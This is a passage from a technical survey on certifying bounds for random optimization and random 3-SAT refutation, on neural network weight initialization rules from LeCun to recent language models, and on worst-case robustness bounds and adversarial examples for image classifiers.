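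The amount of computation, C(ε), was also a concern because an earlier analysis of Montanari's algorithm allowed it to grow exponentially in 1/ε⁴. Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model*, reduce the work to order n²/ε for a modified version, once n is larger than about 1/ε², up to logarithms and a constant. They still assume a form of the physics conjecture, and their count excludes computing the functions that the algorithm applies to each coordinate.

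An efficient algorithm can therefore find signs with a value of 1.52 when n is large, but it does not prove that no other signs reach 1.9. The best upper bound that any known efficient algorithm can certify is 2.

### Random 3-SAT

The same gap between a true statement and a proof of it appeared earlier in logic. A 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause contains three literals (variables or their negations) and is satisfied if at least one of them is true. Any fixed assignment of truth values satisfies each clause of a random formula with probability 7/8, so the expected number of assignments that satisfy every clause is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. This number tends to zero as n grows if m is at least 5.2n, so nearly all such formulas are unsatisfiable.

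*How to refute a random CSP* (2015) defines a refutation algorithm as one that answers either "unsatisfiable" or "fail". It must never call a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and it may fail on only a vanishing fraction of random formulas.

In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed that, for any sufficiently large constant c, a random formula with n variables and cn clauses almost always needs a resolution refutation whose length is exponential in n. Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and combines their remaining literals into a new clause. It refutes a formula by deriving a clause with no literals.

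This theorem does not rule out other methods. In 2002 Uriel Feige proposed the much broader hypothesis that no polynomial-time algorithm refutes most random formulas with cn clauses, however large the constant c. He showed that, if the hypothesis is true, several other problems are hard even to approximate. The hypothesis remains unproved.

More clauses make refutation easier. To see why, give each literal the value +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. If a clause has literal values a, b and d, an assignment satisfies it exactly when (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − d) = 0. Expanding this and adding over all clauses shows that a satisfying assignment must have

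m − (sum of literals) + (sum of pair products) − (sum of triple products) = 0.

The first two sums are at most of order √(nm) for every assignment, and an algorithm can prove this for a given formula. It bounds the sum over literals by comparing how often each variable appears with and without a negation, and the sum over pairs by computing the norm of an n × n matrix. With 10,000 variables and a million clauses, the two bounds are about 140,000 and 245,000, so in a satisfying assignment the triple products would have to sum to at least 615,000. A union bound shows that the maximum of this sum is almost certainly below 120,000, but a refutation has to prove a limit for the given formula.

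The sum of triple products does not fit into a matrix directly, because each term has three variables. The spectral method therefore pairs clauses that share a variable. Multiplying their triple products cancels the shared variable, since its square is 1, and leaves four others. The roughly m²/n pairs fit into a matrix with n² rows, one for each pair of variables, so each row has about m²/n³ non-zero entries. If m is well above n^1.5, each row has many random signs, and they cancel well enough that the matrix norm gives a proof that the triple products cannot add up to m. If m is below n^1.5, most rows are empty. A single entry of ±1 makes the norm at least 1, so the bound on the triple products is at least n^1.5, which is more than m.

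### Short witnesses that nobody can find

Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed in 2006 that short proofs exist for formulas with fewer clauses. Their result, described in *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (2021), gives a polynomial-size witness for most random formulas with about n^1.4 clauses.

A satisfying assignment can make only about √(nm) of the triple products equal to −1. The witness lists more than this many separate sets of clauses, and each set must contain a triple product of −1 under any assignment. For example, suppose four clauses have variables {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6}, with an odd number of negations in total. Every variable occurs twice, so the variables cancel when we multiply the four triple products. The odd number of negations makes the result −1, so at least one of the four must be −1.

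With n^1.4 clauses, there are enough contradictory sets of about n^0.2 clauses each to form a witness. A computer can check a list of these sets quickly, but nobody knows how to find such a list efficiently. The fastest known refutation algorithm for this many clauses takes about 2^(n^0.2) steps. For n = 10¹⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms, the witness has 10¹² sets of 100 clauses each, and the algorithm takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, steps.

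| Number of clauses, ignoring constants in the last two rows | At n = 10,000 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2n | 52,000 | Nearly all formulas are unsatisfiable |
| n^1.4 | 398,000 | Short witnesses exist for nearly all formulas |
| n^1.5 | 1,000,000 | Efficient algorithms find refutations |

*Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) called the gap between n^1.4 and n^1.5 "to a certain extent the frontier open problem" in efficient refutation. Short witnesses may exist for far sparser formulas. A non-rigorous calculation in *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013), using methods from statistical physics, indicates that witnesses of the same type exist whenever there are more than 19 clauses per variable. According to the paper, such witnesses would probably be very difficult to construct.

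### Reductions and quiet planting

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not show that random instances are hard. One alternative is a reduction, which shows that an efficient algorithm for one random problem would also solve another that people believe to be hard. But the reduction must turn random instances of the problem believed to be hard into instances of the other with the right distribution. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues point out in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) that nobody knows how to reduce refuting random 4-SAT formulas to refuting random 3-SAT formulas, even when both have more than n^(1+c) clauses for some c > 0.

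Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein found a reduction for the Gaussian example. They hide a sign vector in a matrix by rotating the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues to line up with that vector, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The hidden signs then give a value of at least 2 − ε/2, so no valid certificate for the altered matrix can be lower. An algorithm that could certify a bound of 2 − ε for most ordinary Gaussian matrices would therefore distinguish them from the altered ones.

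This is called quiet planting. Adding a rank-one matrix would be a simpler way to hide the signs, but it is easy to detect because it pushes the largest eigenvalue from 2 to about 2.5.

Detecting the hidden signs essentially means deciding whether some sign vector is almost perpendicular to all of a given set of slightly fewer than n random vectors in n dimensions. This is difficult because many directions are always perpendicular to fewer than n vectors, and the algorithm must tell whether one of them is a sign vector. If there were more than n vectors, a perpendicular direction would be unusual, and an eigenvalue calculation would reveal it.

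Nobody has proved that this detection problem is hard. The conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify any constant below 2 therefore depends on evidence from low-degree polynomials.

### Sum-of-squares proofs

Another approach is to prove that one powerful family of methods fails. A sum-of-squares proof writes the difference between a bound and the quantity it limits as a sum of squares of polynomials, using the fact that xᵢ² = 1. The eigenvalue bound is a simple example. If W has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ with perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of length 1, then

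λn − x′Wx = (λ − λ₁)(v₁ · x)² + … + (λ − λₙ)(vₙ · x)².

The right-hand side is never negative if λ is at least the largest eigenvalue. This proof has degree 2. Higher degrees allow stronger proofs, and degree n is enough to find the exact maximum over n signs, but the time needed to search for a proof grows roughly like n raised to the degree.

For the Gaussian example, higher degrees bring little improvement. *A Tight Degree 4 Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2019) shows that degree 4 does no better than the eigenvalue bound for large n. Ghosh, Jeronimo and colleagues (2020) prove the same for degree n^δ, for some constant δ > 0, in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes*. Searching for proofs of that degree takes more than polynomial time. For random 3-SAT with n^1.4 clauses, the known lower bound for sum-of-squares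 methods matches the 2^(n^0.2) running time.

These theorems need no unproved assumption, but they cover only one family of proofs, and other methods can succeed where it fails. For example, checking whether an assignment can make every triple product equal to +1 means checking whether a system of linear equations modulo 2 has a solution. Gaussian elimination typically finds a contradiction with slightly more than n clauses, while sum-of-squares methods need about n^1.5. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) lists sum-of-squares methods among several popular predictors of hardness that fail on an example of this kind.

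Gaussian elimination does not refute random 3-SAT, because a satisfying assignment may make some of the triple products equal −1. Even a few such exceptions make the elimination fail, since each step combines equations and spreads their errors.

### The low-degree conjecture and its counterexamples

The low-degree method is a way to test whether a polynomial in the entries of an instance can distinguish ordinary instances from planted ones. The advantage of a polynomial is the difference between its averages on the two kinds of instance, divided by its standard deviation on ordinary ones. The method is to find the largest advantage of any polynomial up to some degree D.

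Degrees slightly above ln n are particularly important because polynomials of such degrees can closely approximate the operator norm, as in Füredi and Komlós's proof, and so can imitate many spectral algorithms. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein proved that the advantage stays bounded in their detection problem.

Samuel Hopkins proposed in 2018 that a bounded advantage indicates real hardness under suitable conditions. In the version for graphs, an ordinary instance includes each possible edge independently with probability 1/2, and the planted distribution does not depend on how the vertices are numbered. If the advantage stays bounded up to degree (ln n)^(1+c) for some c > 0, the conjecture is that no polynomial-time test can reliably recognize planted graphs after a fixed fraction of their edges is randomly redrawn.

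The redrawing is meant to exclude fragile methods such as Gaussian elimination. The symmetry condition is needed because error-correcting codes are counterexamples without it. In some codes, any small set of digits looks exactly random, yet a decoder can easily recognize a slightly corrupted codeword. The parity signs that are independent in pairs but not all together are a simple case of this.

A stronger form of the conjecture also predicts running times. If the advantage stays bounded up to degree D, a reliable test should take about n^D steps, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. Buhai and colleagues disproved this form in 2025. They write the values of a random polynomial over a finite number system in binary, in a few rows of a large random table, and then shuffle the table's numbering. Any set of fewer than almost n entries looks exactly random, so the advantage is zero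 up to nearly degree n. But a test can guess which rows hold the data in n^(O(log n)) attempts and recover the polynomial with a decoding algorithm that works even though some entries have been redrawn.

That test still takes more than polynomial time, so Hopkins's original version stood for another year. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted it with graphs that satisfy all its conditions. For any fixed r ≥ 3, the advantage is zero up to degree of order (log n)^(r−1), but a test can recognize the graphs in order n² steps, about the time needed to read the input. The test takes a small part of the table of edges, adds products of its rows as new rows and calculates the rank of the enlarged table. In the planted graphs, the rank is too low because the edges come from low-degree polynomials, whose products still have fairly low degree. The test works as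 long as the redrawn fraction is small enough, which is enough to refute the conjecture because the conjecture covers every fixed fraction.

Both constructions deliberately hide algebraic structure, but the method also fails on a more natural problem. Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, study a special case of finding a subspace that contains an unusual share of the data. They give a simple polynomial-time algorithm that tolerates noise, although low-degree polynomials fail even at degrees up to some power of n. The ordinary data in this problem are not uniformly random, so the example lies outside Hopkins's conjecture. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives another example with noise, but without the symmetry the conjecture requires. The low-degree method suggests that this problem is exponentially hard, yet a polynomial-time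 algorithm exists.

The method still has some support from a theorem, cited by Mao, about planted distributions that are unchanged by any rearrangement of the individual entries. This is a much stronger symmetry than being unchanged when a graph's vertices are renumbered. If the advantage vanishes up to a sufficiently high degree, no test at all can reliably detect such a distribution after noise is added. For other problems, Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains easy to detect after noise, but finding a natural condition that does this is an open problem.

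Researchers also continue to use the method as evidence, for example in *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026). Buhai and colleagues advise significant caution about relying on it for new problems, such as those in cryptography. For well-studied problems, they think decades of failure to find a better algorithm are perhaps as strong as any other evidence of hardness. The counterexamples do not provide a certificate below 2 for the Gaussian matrix or affect the sum-of-squares theorem of Ghosh and colleagues. But the evidence that no efficient method can do better is now weaker than it was in 2019.

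None of this evidence proves that Gaussian matrices or random formulas lack short certificates. The low-degree method concerns how hard it is to find an answer, and the lower bounds for resolution and sum-of-squares proofs each concern one type of proof. Showing that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any type would prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP, which are both open problems. Even proving the weaker claim that no efficient algorithm can find certificates would settle the second problem.

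## Setting the initial weights of neural networks, 1998 to 2026

Engineers usually set a new neural network's weights to random numbers before training it. They choose the scale of these numbers so that the sums inside the network are a convenient size after their terms partly cancel.

A layer of a neural network computes n weighted sums of its input numbers and applies the same nonlinear function to each. Two common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The width of a network is the number of sums, or units, in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors.

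### The variance recursion

Suppose the inputs x₁, …, xₙ to a unit are fixed and the weights w₁, …, wₙ are independent, with mean zero and variance v. Products of different terms average to zero, so

E[(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)²] = v(x₁² + … + xₙ²) = nv × (average of the xᵢ²).

In a network of width n whose weights have size 1, each layer of weighted sums makes the signal √n times larger. At width 1,024 the factor is 32, and ten layers without a nonlinear function would multiply the signal by about 10¹⁵. Tanh prevents this growth, but large sums land on the flat parts of its curve, where a small change in a weight has almost no effect. LibreTexts' *Weight initialization* uses 1,000 inputs and weights of standard deviation 1 as its example of a scale to improve on. If every input is 1, a typical sum has size about 32, which is far out on the flat part of tanh.

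Setting v = 1/n, known as LeCun's rule, keeps the average square of the signal constant. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) included the rule among its practical tricks for training. At width 1,024, it gives the weights a standard deviation of 1/32, or about 0.031.

Training also sends a signal in the opposite direction. To find out how each weight affects the error, backpropagation starts at the output and passes gradients (rates of change) down through the layers. A unit then receives a sum over the units of the layer above, so the variance that keeps gradients steady is 1 divided by the number of outputs. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed a compromise between the two conditions,

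v = 2 / (number of inputs + number of outputs).

For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 256 outputs, this initialization multiplies the average square by 1.6 in the forward pass and by 0.4 in the backward pass. If all layers have the same width, both factors are exactly 1.

The usual method at the time drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). The average square then falls by a factor of about 3 per layer. Glorot and Bengio's networks had at most five hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), so the signal survived, though training was slower. Deeper networks can fail to train with this variance. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, lists it as PyTorch's setting and tests it on 32-layer tanh networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The networks reached 11% accuracy, about the same as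 always giving the same digit.

Glorot and Bengio treated the nonlinear function as a straight line, which is reasonable for tanh near zero but not for ReLU. A weighted sum with random weights is as likely to be negative as positive, so ReLU outputs zero half the time and halves the average square. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, therefore doubled the variance to v = 2/n. After L layers the average square is

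(nv/2)ᴸ

times its initial value. They also showed that one of the two conditions is enough. If the forward signal stays constant, the change in the gradient across the whole network depends only on the first and last widths, because the ratios for the layers between cancel.

Small errors in the variance compound with depth. The table gives the root-mean-square size of the signal in a ReLU network of width 1,024, relative to its size at the start.

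| Standard deviation of the weights | Variance compared with He's rule | 10 layers | 30 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 times | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10¹³⁵ |
| 0.0464 | 10% too high | 1.6 | 4.2 | 117 |
| 0.0444 | 1% too high | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| 0.0442 | He's rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0419 | 10% too low | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| 0.0313 | Half (LeCun's rule) | 0.03 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

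Kaiming He and colleagues compared their rule with Glorot and Bengio's, which lacks the factor 2. With 22 layers, networks trained under both rules, but the error began to fall earlier under the new one. With 30 layers, only the network using the new rule trained, because the gradients vanished under the older rule. On a 14-layer network the two rules gave almost the same final error, 33.8% and 33.9%, so the new rule's benefit was that it made deeper networks trainable. The calculation also explained an earlier failure to train deep networks whose initial weights had a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. In a network with ten convolutional layers, that choice made the gradient reaching the second layer about 17,000 times smaller than it would have been under the new rule.

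### Independence by construction

A programmer can make the initial weights independent by drawing them independently, much as stochastic rounding gives rounding errors a mean of zero. Cramér could only suppose that primes behave like independent draws.

Weights with random signs make a layer's inputs cancel even when those inputs are not independent, because the variance calculation holds for any fixed inputs. If all the weights were positive, ReLU outputs would add up to order n, since they are never negative. Glorot and Bengio, and later He and colleagues, nevertheless assumed independent inputs. Nguyen (2021), in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*, calls the original derivations heuristic and replaces them with a proof for ReLU networks.

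The argument holds only for inputs chosen independently of the weights, since someone who knows the weights can pick an input whose signal grows faster. It also holds only at the start of training. Glorot and Bengio noted that the weights soon come to depend on the signals, and the simple variance calculation then no longer applies.

### Two inputs and the edge of chaos

A network that keeps its signals at a constant size is still useless if it gives nearly the same output for every input. Deep ReLU networks initialized with He's rule tend to do this. For two perpendicular inputs, which have a correlation of 0, the correlation between their signals in a very wide network is 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after ten and 0.996 after a hundred.

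Ben Poole and colleagues analysed this process in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). Consider two inputs that differ only slightly. If a unit's weighted sum changes by a small amount δ, its output changes by about δ times the slope of the nonlinear function there. The next layer adds up these changes with random weights, so they cancel like any other signal. In a wide network, each layer therefore multiplies the squared distance between the two signals by

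χ = nv × (average squared slope).

Nearby signals merge as they pass through the layers if χ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and move apart if χ is above 1 (the chaotic phase). The boundary, χ = 1, is the edge of chaos. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average square is 1/2 and the boundary is at v = 2/n, which is He's rule. For ReLU the edge of chaos is this single point, with no biases (constants added to the weighted sums), according to *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019). Even there the correlation between signals tends to 1, but more slowly than exponentially. For tanh the edge is a line of settings, including weight variance 1.95/n with bias variance 0.09.

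In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that the same factor χ governs the gradients, which vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Their derivation assumes that backpropagation uses fresh random weights, although it uses the same weights as the forward pass. Measurements on random networks of 240 layers agreed well with the result.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on two sets of images. In the ordered phase, a small squared distance shrinks by a factor of e every −1/ln χ layers, and networks could be trained to about six times this depth. The limit is about 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 600 for χ = 0.99. They could not explain why the multiple is six. With dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, switching off even 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to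 about 100 layers, because two copies of the same input then pass through different sets of units and no setting preserves their similarity exactly.

### Typical networks at finite width

He initialization keeps the signal's square constant on average over all random networks, but in most individual networks the square shrinks. Suppose each layer multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. A typical deep network has about as many factors of 1.5 as of 0.5, and each pair multiplies the square by 0.75. The mean stays constant because a few networks have many more factors of 1.5, which makes their squares very large.

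In a layer of n units, the factor that multiplies the signal's squared length is an average over those units, so it varies by a relative amount of order 1/√n. The average of its logarithm is then below zero by half its relative variance. For ReLU with He's rule, the relative variance is 5/n, so each layer typically multiplies the squared length by exp(−2.5/n). After 100 layers, 78% of the squared length remains at width 1,024 but only 2% at width 64. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) proves a law of large numbers and a central limit theorem for the logarithm of the signal's length in such networks, and proposes raising the weight variance until the typical growth rate is exactly zero.

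Caesar extends the calculation to the distance between two inputs. For tanh networks with bias variance 0.05, the typical distance stays constant at a value of nv about 8/n higher than in the infinitely wide case. The difference is 0.008 at width 1,024 and about 0.12 at width 64. At width 64, the median squared gradient falls over 96 layers to 8% of its initial value on the uncorrected edge and to 83% on the corrected edge. Earlier papers had disagreed about whether the edge moves. Caesar attributes the disagreement to a difference in method, since the calculations followed the mean over many networks and the simulations followed single networks.

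The 1/n correction affects training less than one would expect from these figures. For each rule, Caesar trained 100 tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 units, without the normalization and residual connections that most deep networks use. LeCun's rule gave an average accuracy of 71% and He's rule 57%. A new rule that uses the corrected edge, a chosen signal size and a rescaled first layer reached 90%. Without the 1/n correction it reached 89%, a difference within the statistical error.

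Orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, helped more. Sylvester's matrix divided by 32 is one example. With orthogonal weights, even the simplest scale gave 94%. Only the nonlinear function then makes the signal's size vary from network to network.

### Dividing by √n or by n

Let the output of a network be a scaled sum of n terms aᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the output of unit i in the last hidden layer and aᵢ is a random weight of size about 1. Dividing the sum by √n gives an output of size about 1 at the start of training. Dividing it by n gives a much smaller output at the start, but keeps the output from becoming too large if the terms become aligned during training.

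| At width 1,024 | Sum divided by √n | Sum divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output at the start | 1 | 0.03 |
| Output if n terms of size 1 are all aligned | 32 | 1 |
| Shift in every term that moves the output by 1 | 0.03 | 1 |

When the sum is divided by √n, the central limit theorem applies as n grows. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the untrained network then approaches a Gaussian process. In a Gaussian process, the outputs for any collection of inputs are jointly normal. Training needs to shift each term by only about 1/√n, so in the limit the hidden units hardly change, and the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. This is called the neural tangent kernel limit.

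With division by n, the output is an average over units and starts near zero by the law of large numbers. Each term must change by an amount of order 1 to have an effect, so the hidden units keep learning however wide the network is. This is the mean-field limit, which describes the network by the distribution of its units' weights. (Schoenholz and colleagues also call their theory mean-field, but its sums use the 1/√n scale.)

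### Adding up residual branches

In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing the input. The final signal is therefore the original signal plus the sum of all the blocks' corrections, and these corrections can cancel too.

Most language models are transformers, whose blocks each contain two such branches, one for attention and one feed-forward. Each branch usually normalizes its input to a standard size, so all the branches add about the same variance. The last matrix in a branch starts with independent weights of mean zero, so the branch's output averages to zero whatever the earlier branches produced. The outputs are therefore martingale differences, which means their variances add. With 48 blocks there are 96 branches, and their sum is typically √96, or about 9.8, times as large as one of them. Dividing the initial weights of each branch's last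 matrix by √96 brings the sum back to the size of one branch. If the outputs all pointed in the same direction, their sum would be 96 times as large as one of them, and would still be about 9.8 times too large after this scaling.

Without normalization, a branch's output grows with its input and the growth compounds. *Deep Residual Networks and Weight Initialization* (2017) calculates that each ReLU block with weight variance v multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + nv/2. With He's rule this factor is 2, so 100 blocks multiply the variance by about 10³⁰. Setting v to c/(nL) instead, for L blocks and some constant c, limits the total growth to a factor of e^(c/2). Fixup, described in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), also trains very deep residual networks without normalization by choosing the initial weights and the scale of the branches.

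### Initial scales in 2025 and 2026

Recent language models still follow the pattern of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives the standard deviation of GPT-2's initial weights as 0.02, with an extra factor of 1/√N for the weights of its N residual layers. The 0.02 does not depend on width and agrees with LeCun's rule only at a width of 2,500.

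*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) instead sets the initial scale of ordinary matrices according to their number of inputs, and keeps 0.02 only for the vectors that represent words or parts of words. With N blocks, the last matrix of each branch gets a further factor of 1/√(2N). The paper's justification for this factor is that the branches are uncorrelated at the start.

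*ArchSpace* (2026) draws initial weights with a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)) for width d, cuts off values beyond three standard deviations, and divides the last matrix of each branch by the square root of the number of blocks. At width 1,024, the standard deviation before that division is 0.0198, almost the same as GPT-2's. Both are well below the 0.031 given by LeCun's rule, but normalization stops the difference from compounding.

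Scaling residual branches at initialization does not remove every difficulty with depth. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested phasing in the residual branches during training, on models with 130 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Combined with a depth-scaled initialization, this method lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) at three model sizes, from 14.63 to 14.28, from 12.29 to 11.72 and from 10.30 to 9.84.

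The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, can also make the initial scale less important. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) compared several ways of scaling initial weights and residual branches at three depths. With its optimizer, the best learning rate stayed at about 1/4 in every case. When the residual connections were unscaled, scaling the initial weights with depth barely improved the final loss.

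## Worst-case bounds through many layers, 2013 to 2026

He's rule keeps a typical signal at a constant size as it passes through a random network. But a guarantee about a network usually has to cover every input in some range. An image classifier, for example, should give the same answer for every image that looks identical to a given one. The simplest proofs of this kind bound the effect of a change one layer at a time, and in a wide, deep network their bounds can be hundreds or even millions of times too large.

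### Multiplying operator norms

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that neural networks classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network give a different answer. In every case they found a change that people could barely see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

Random changes reduced accuracy much less than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but about half of the answers were still correct.

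The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest possible ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. Szegedy and colleagues bounded it layer by layer. Suppose two inputs to a layer with weight matrix W differ by a vector r. Their weighted sums differ by Wr, because the biases cancel, and the length of Wr is at most the operator norm of W times the length of r. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the layer's outputs differ by no more than the weighted sums do. Repeating this for L layers gives

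Lipschitz constant ≤ (norm of W₁) × (norm of W₂) × … × (norm of W_L).

The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* gives the same bound. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the bounds for the eight weight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues warned that a large product does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would rule them out.

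### Interval propagation

Interval propagation calculates a range for every unit. It starts with a box, in which each input can vary separately by up to ε. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe each range by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. If the inputs to a layer have centres c and radii r, the weighted sums have

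centres Wc + b and radii |W|r,

where b contains the biases and |W| is W with every minus sign removed. This is the triangle inequality applied to each unit. The method then applies ReLU to both ends of each range and moves on to the next layer. At the output, it bounds the difference between each wrong class's score and the correct class's score. If all these differences must be negative, no input in the box changes the answer.

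The ranges contain no information about how the units are related. Let x₁ and x₂ each vary between −1 and 1, and let two units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each unit has the range −2 to 2. If a unit in the next layer adds their outputs, its calculated range is −4 to 4, but the sum is 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2.

This can make a proof fail. In a small example by Mao and colleagues, the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 less than the correct one, but interval propagation only shows that it scores at most 0.6 more.

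### An eight-layer random network

In one example, a network has eight layers and no biases. Each layer applies a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of independent normal weights with variance 2/1,024, followed by ReLU. A small random change to the input keeps about the same length through all eight layers, so its typical gain is about 1.

The operator norm of each matrix is close to 2√n × √(2/n), or 2.83. Over eight layers, the product is about 4,096.

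For intervals, a layer's gain depends on the sum of the absolute values in each row of its weight matrix. The average absolute weight is about 0.035, so the absolute values in a row of 1,024 weights add up to about 36. If we use only the fact that ReLU never widens a range, the bound after eight layers is 36⁸, or about 3 trillion.

Applying ReLU to the ends of the ranges lowers this bound. In a very small box, about half of the units are inactive (their weighted sums stay negative throughout the box), so their outputs have radius 0. In a large box, most ranges extend about equally far on both sides of zero, and ReLU cuts off the negative half. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculate that ReLU halves the average radius. Each layer then multiplies the radius by √(n/π), which is about 18 at width 1,024, and the bound after eight layers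 is about 11 billion. In an untrained network, they measured a factor of 19.15 for a layer with 1,152 inputs, as the formula predicts.

The true maximum is much smaller. For changes too small to switch any unit on or off, the network acts as a single matrix. If we treat the pattern of active units as unrelated to the weights, random matrix theory gives this matrix an operator norm of about 6.6. Under the same assumption, a change within a box of radius ε can alter an active output unit by about 36ε but cannot alter an inactive one, so the average is about 18ε.

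| | Length of the output change, for an input change of length 1 | Average change in an output unit, for a box of radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 1 | 1 |
| True maximum for small changes near a typical input (heuristic) | 6.6 | 18 |
| Product of operator norms | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Interval propagation | – | 11 billion |
| Product of absolute row sums | – | 3 trillion |

The second column scales small changes up in proportion. Its third entry is 32 times 4,096 because changing each of 1,024 inputs by 1 produces a total change of length 32.

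The bounds are loose because no single input is the worst for every layer, as in the earlier example of applying Sylvester's matrix twice. The first matrix stretches one input direction by 2.83, but the result points in a direction unrelated to the second matrix, which stretches it by only about 1.4, the typical amount before ReLU. With interval bounds, an input change that matches the signs of one unit's weights alters that unit's sum by 36ε but a typical other unit's sum by only about 1.4ε. But the bound for the next layer covers the case where all 1,024 sums change by 36ε at once, in whichever directions affect that layer most.

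With two linear layers, multiplying the matrices first gives the exact radii, |W₂W₁|r, while interval propagation gives |W₂||W₁|r. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of n products. The exact formula takes absolute values after summing, so positive and negative products partly cancel. For independent normal weights, Mao and colleagues prove that the average exact radius is about √(π/(2n)) times the average interval radius. At width 1,024 this ratio is 0.039, so the interval bound is about 26 times too large, or about 18 times with a ReLU between the layers.

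They also prove that the ratio of the exact range to the calculated range falls exponentially with depth. Widening the network makes interval propagation worse at every layer, whereas the operator norm of a random layer stays at 2.83. Rescaling the weights cannot help, because it changes both ranges by the same factor.

### Adversarial perturbations of linear units

For one linear unit, the triangle inequality gives the true maximum change in output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reach this maximum by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. If the n weights have average absolute value m, the output rises by εmn. Changing each input by ε with a random sign typically changes the output by only about εm√n.

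A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose a unit's weights all have size 1/√150,528, and each input value changes by 0.007, less than two of its 255 brightness steps. The output typically changes by about 0.007 if the signs of those changes are random, but by 2.7 if they are chosen to maximise the effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is the main reason adversarial examples exist. They suggested that deep networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes can add up. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. To attack a network, they calculated the gradient of its error with respect to each input, then moved every input by ε in the direction that increased the error. This requires only one pass of backpropagation.

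The method is exact for a linear classifier. A linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits attacked with ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, the same attack made a nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of images. Training the network on attacked images reduced its error rate under attack to 17.9%. Training it on images with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, because the noise mostly cancels.

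The explanation is disputed for trained deep networks. If it were right, an image and its adversarial version would usually lie in the same region, within which no unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they usually lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones.

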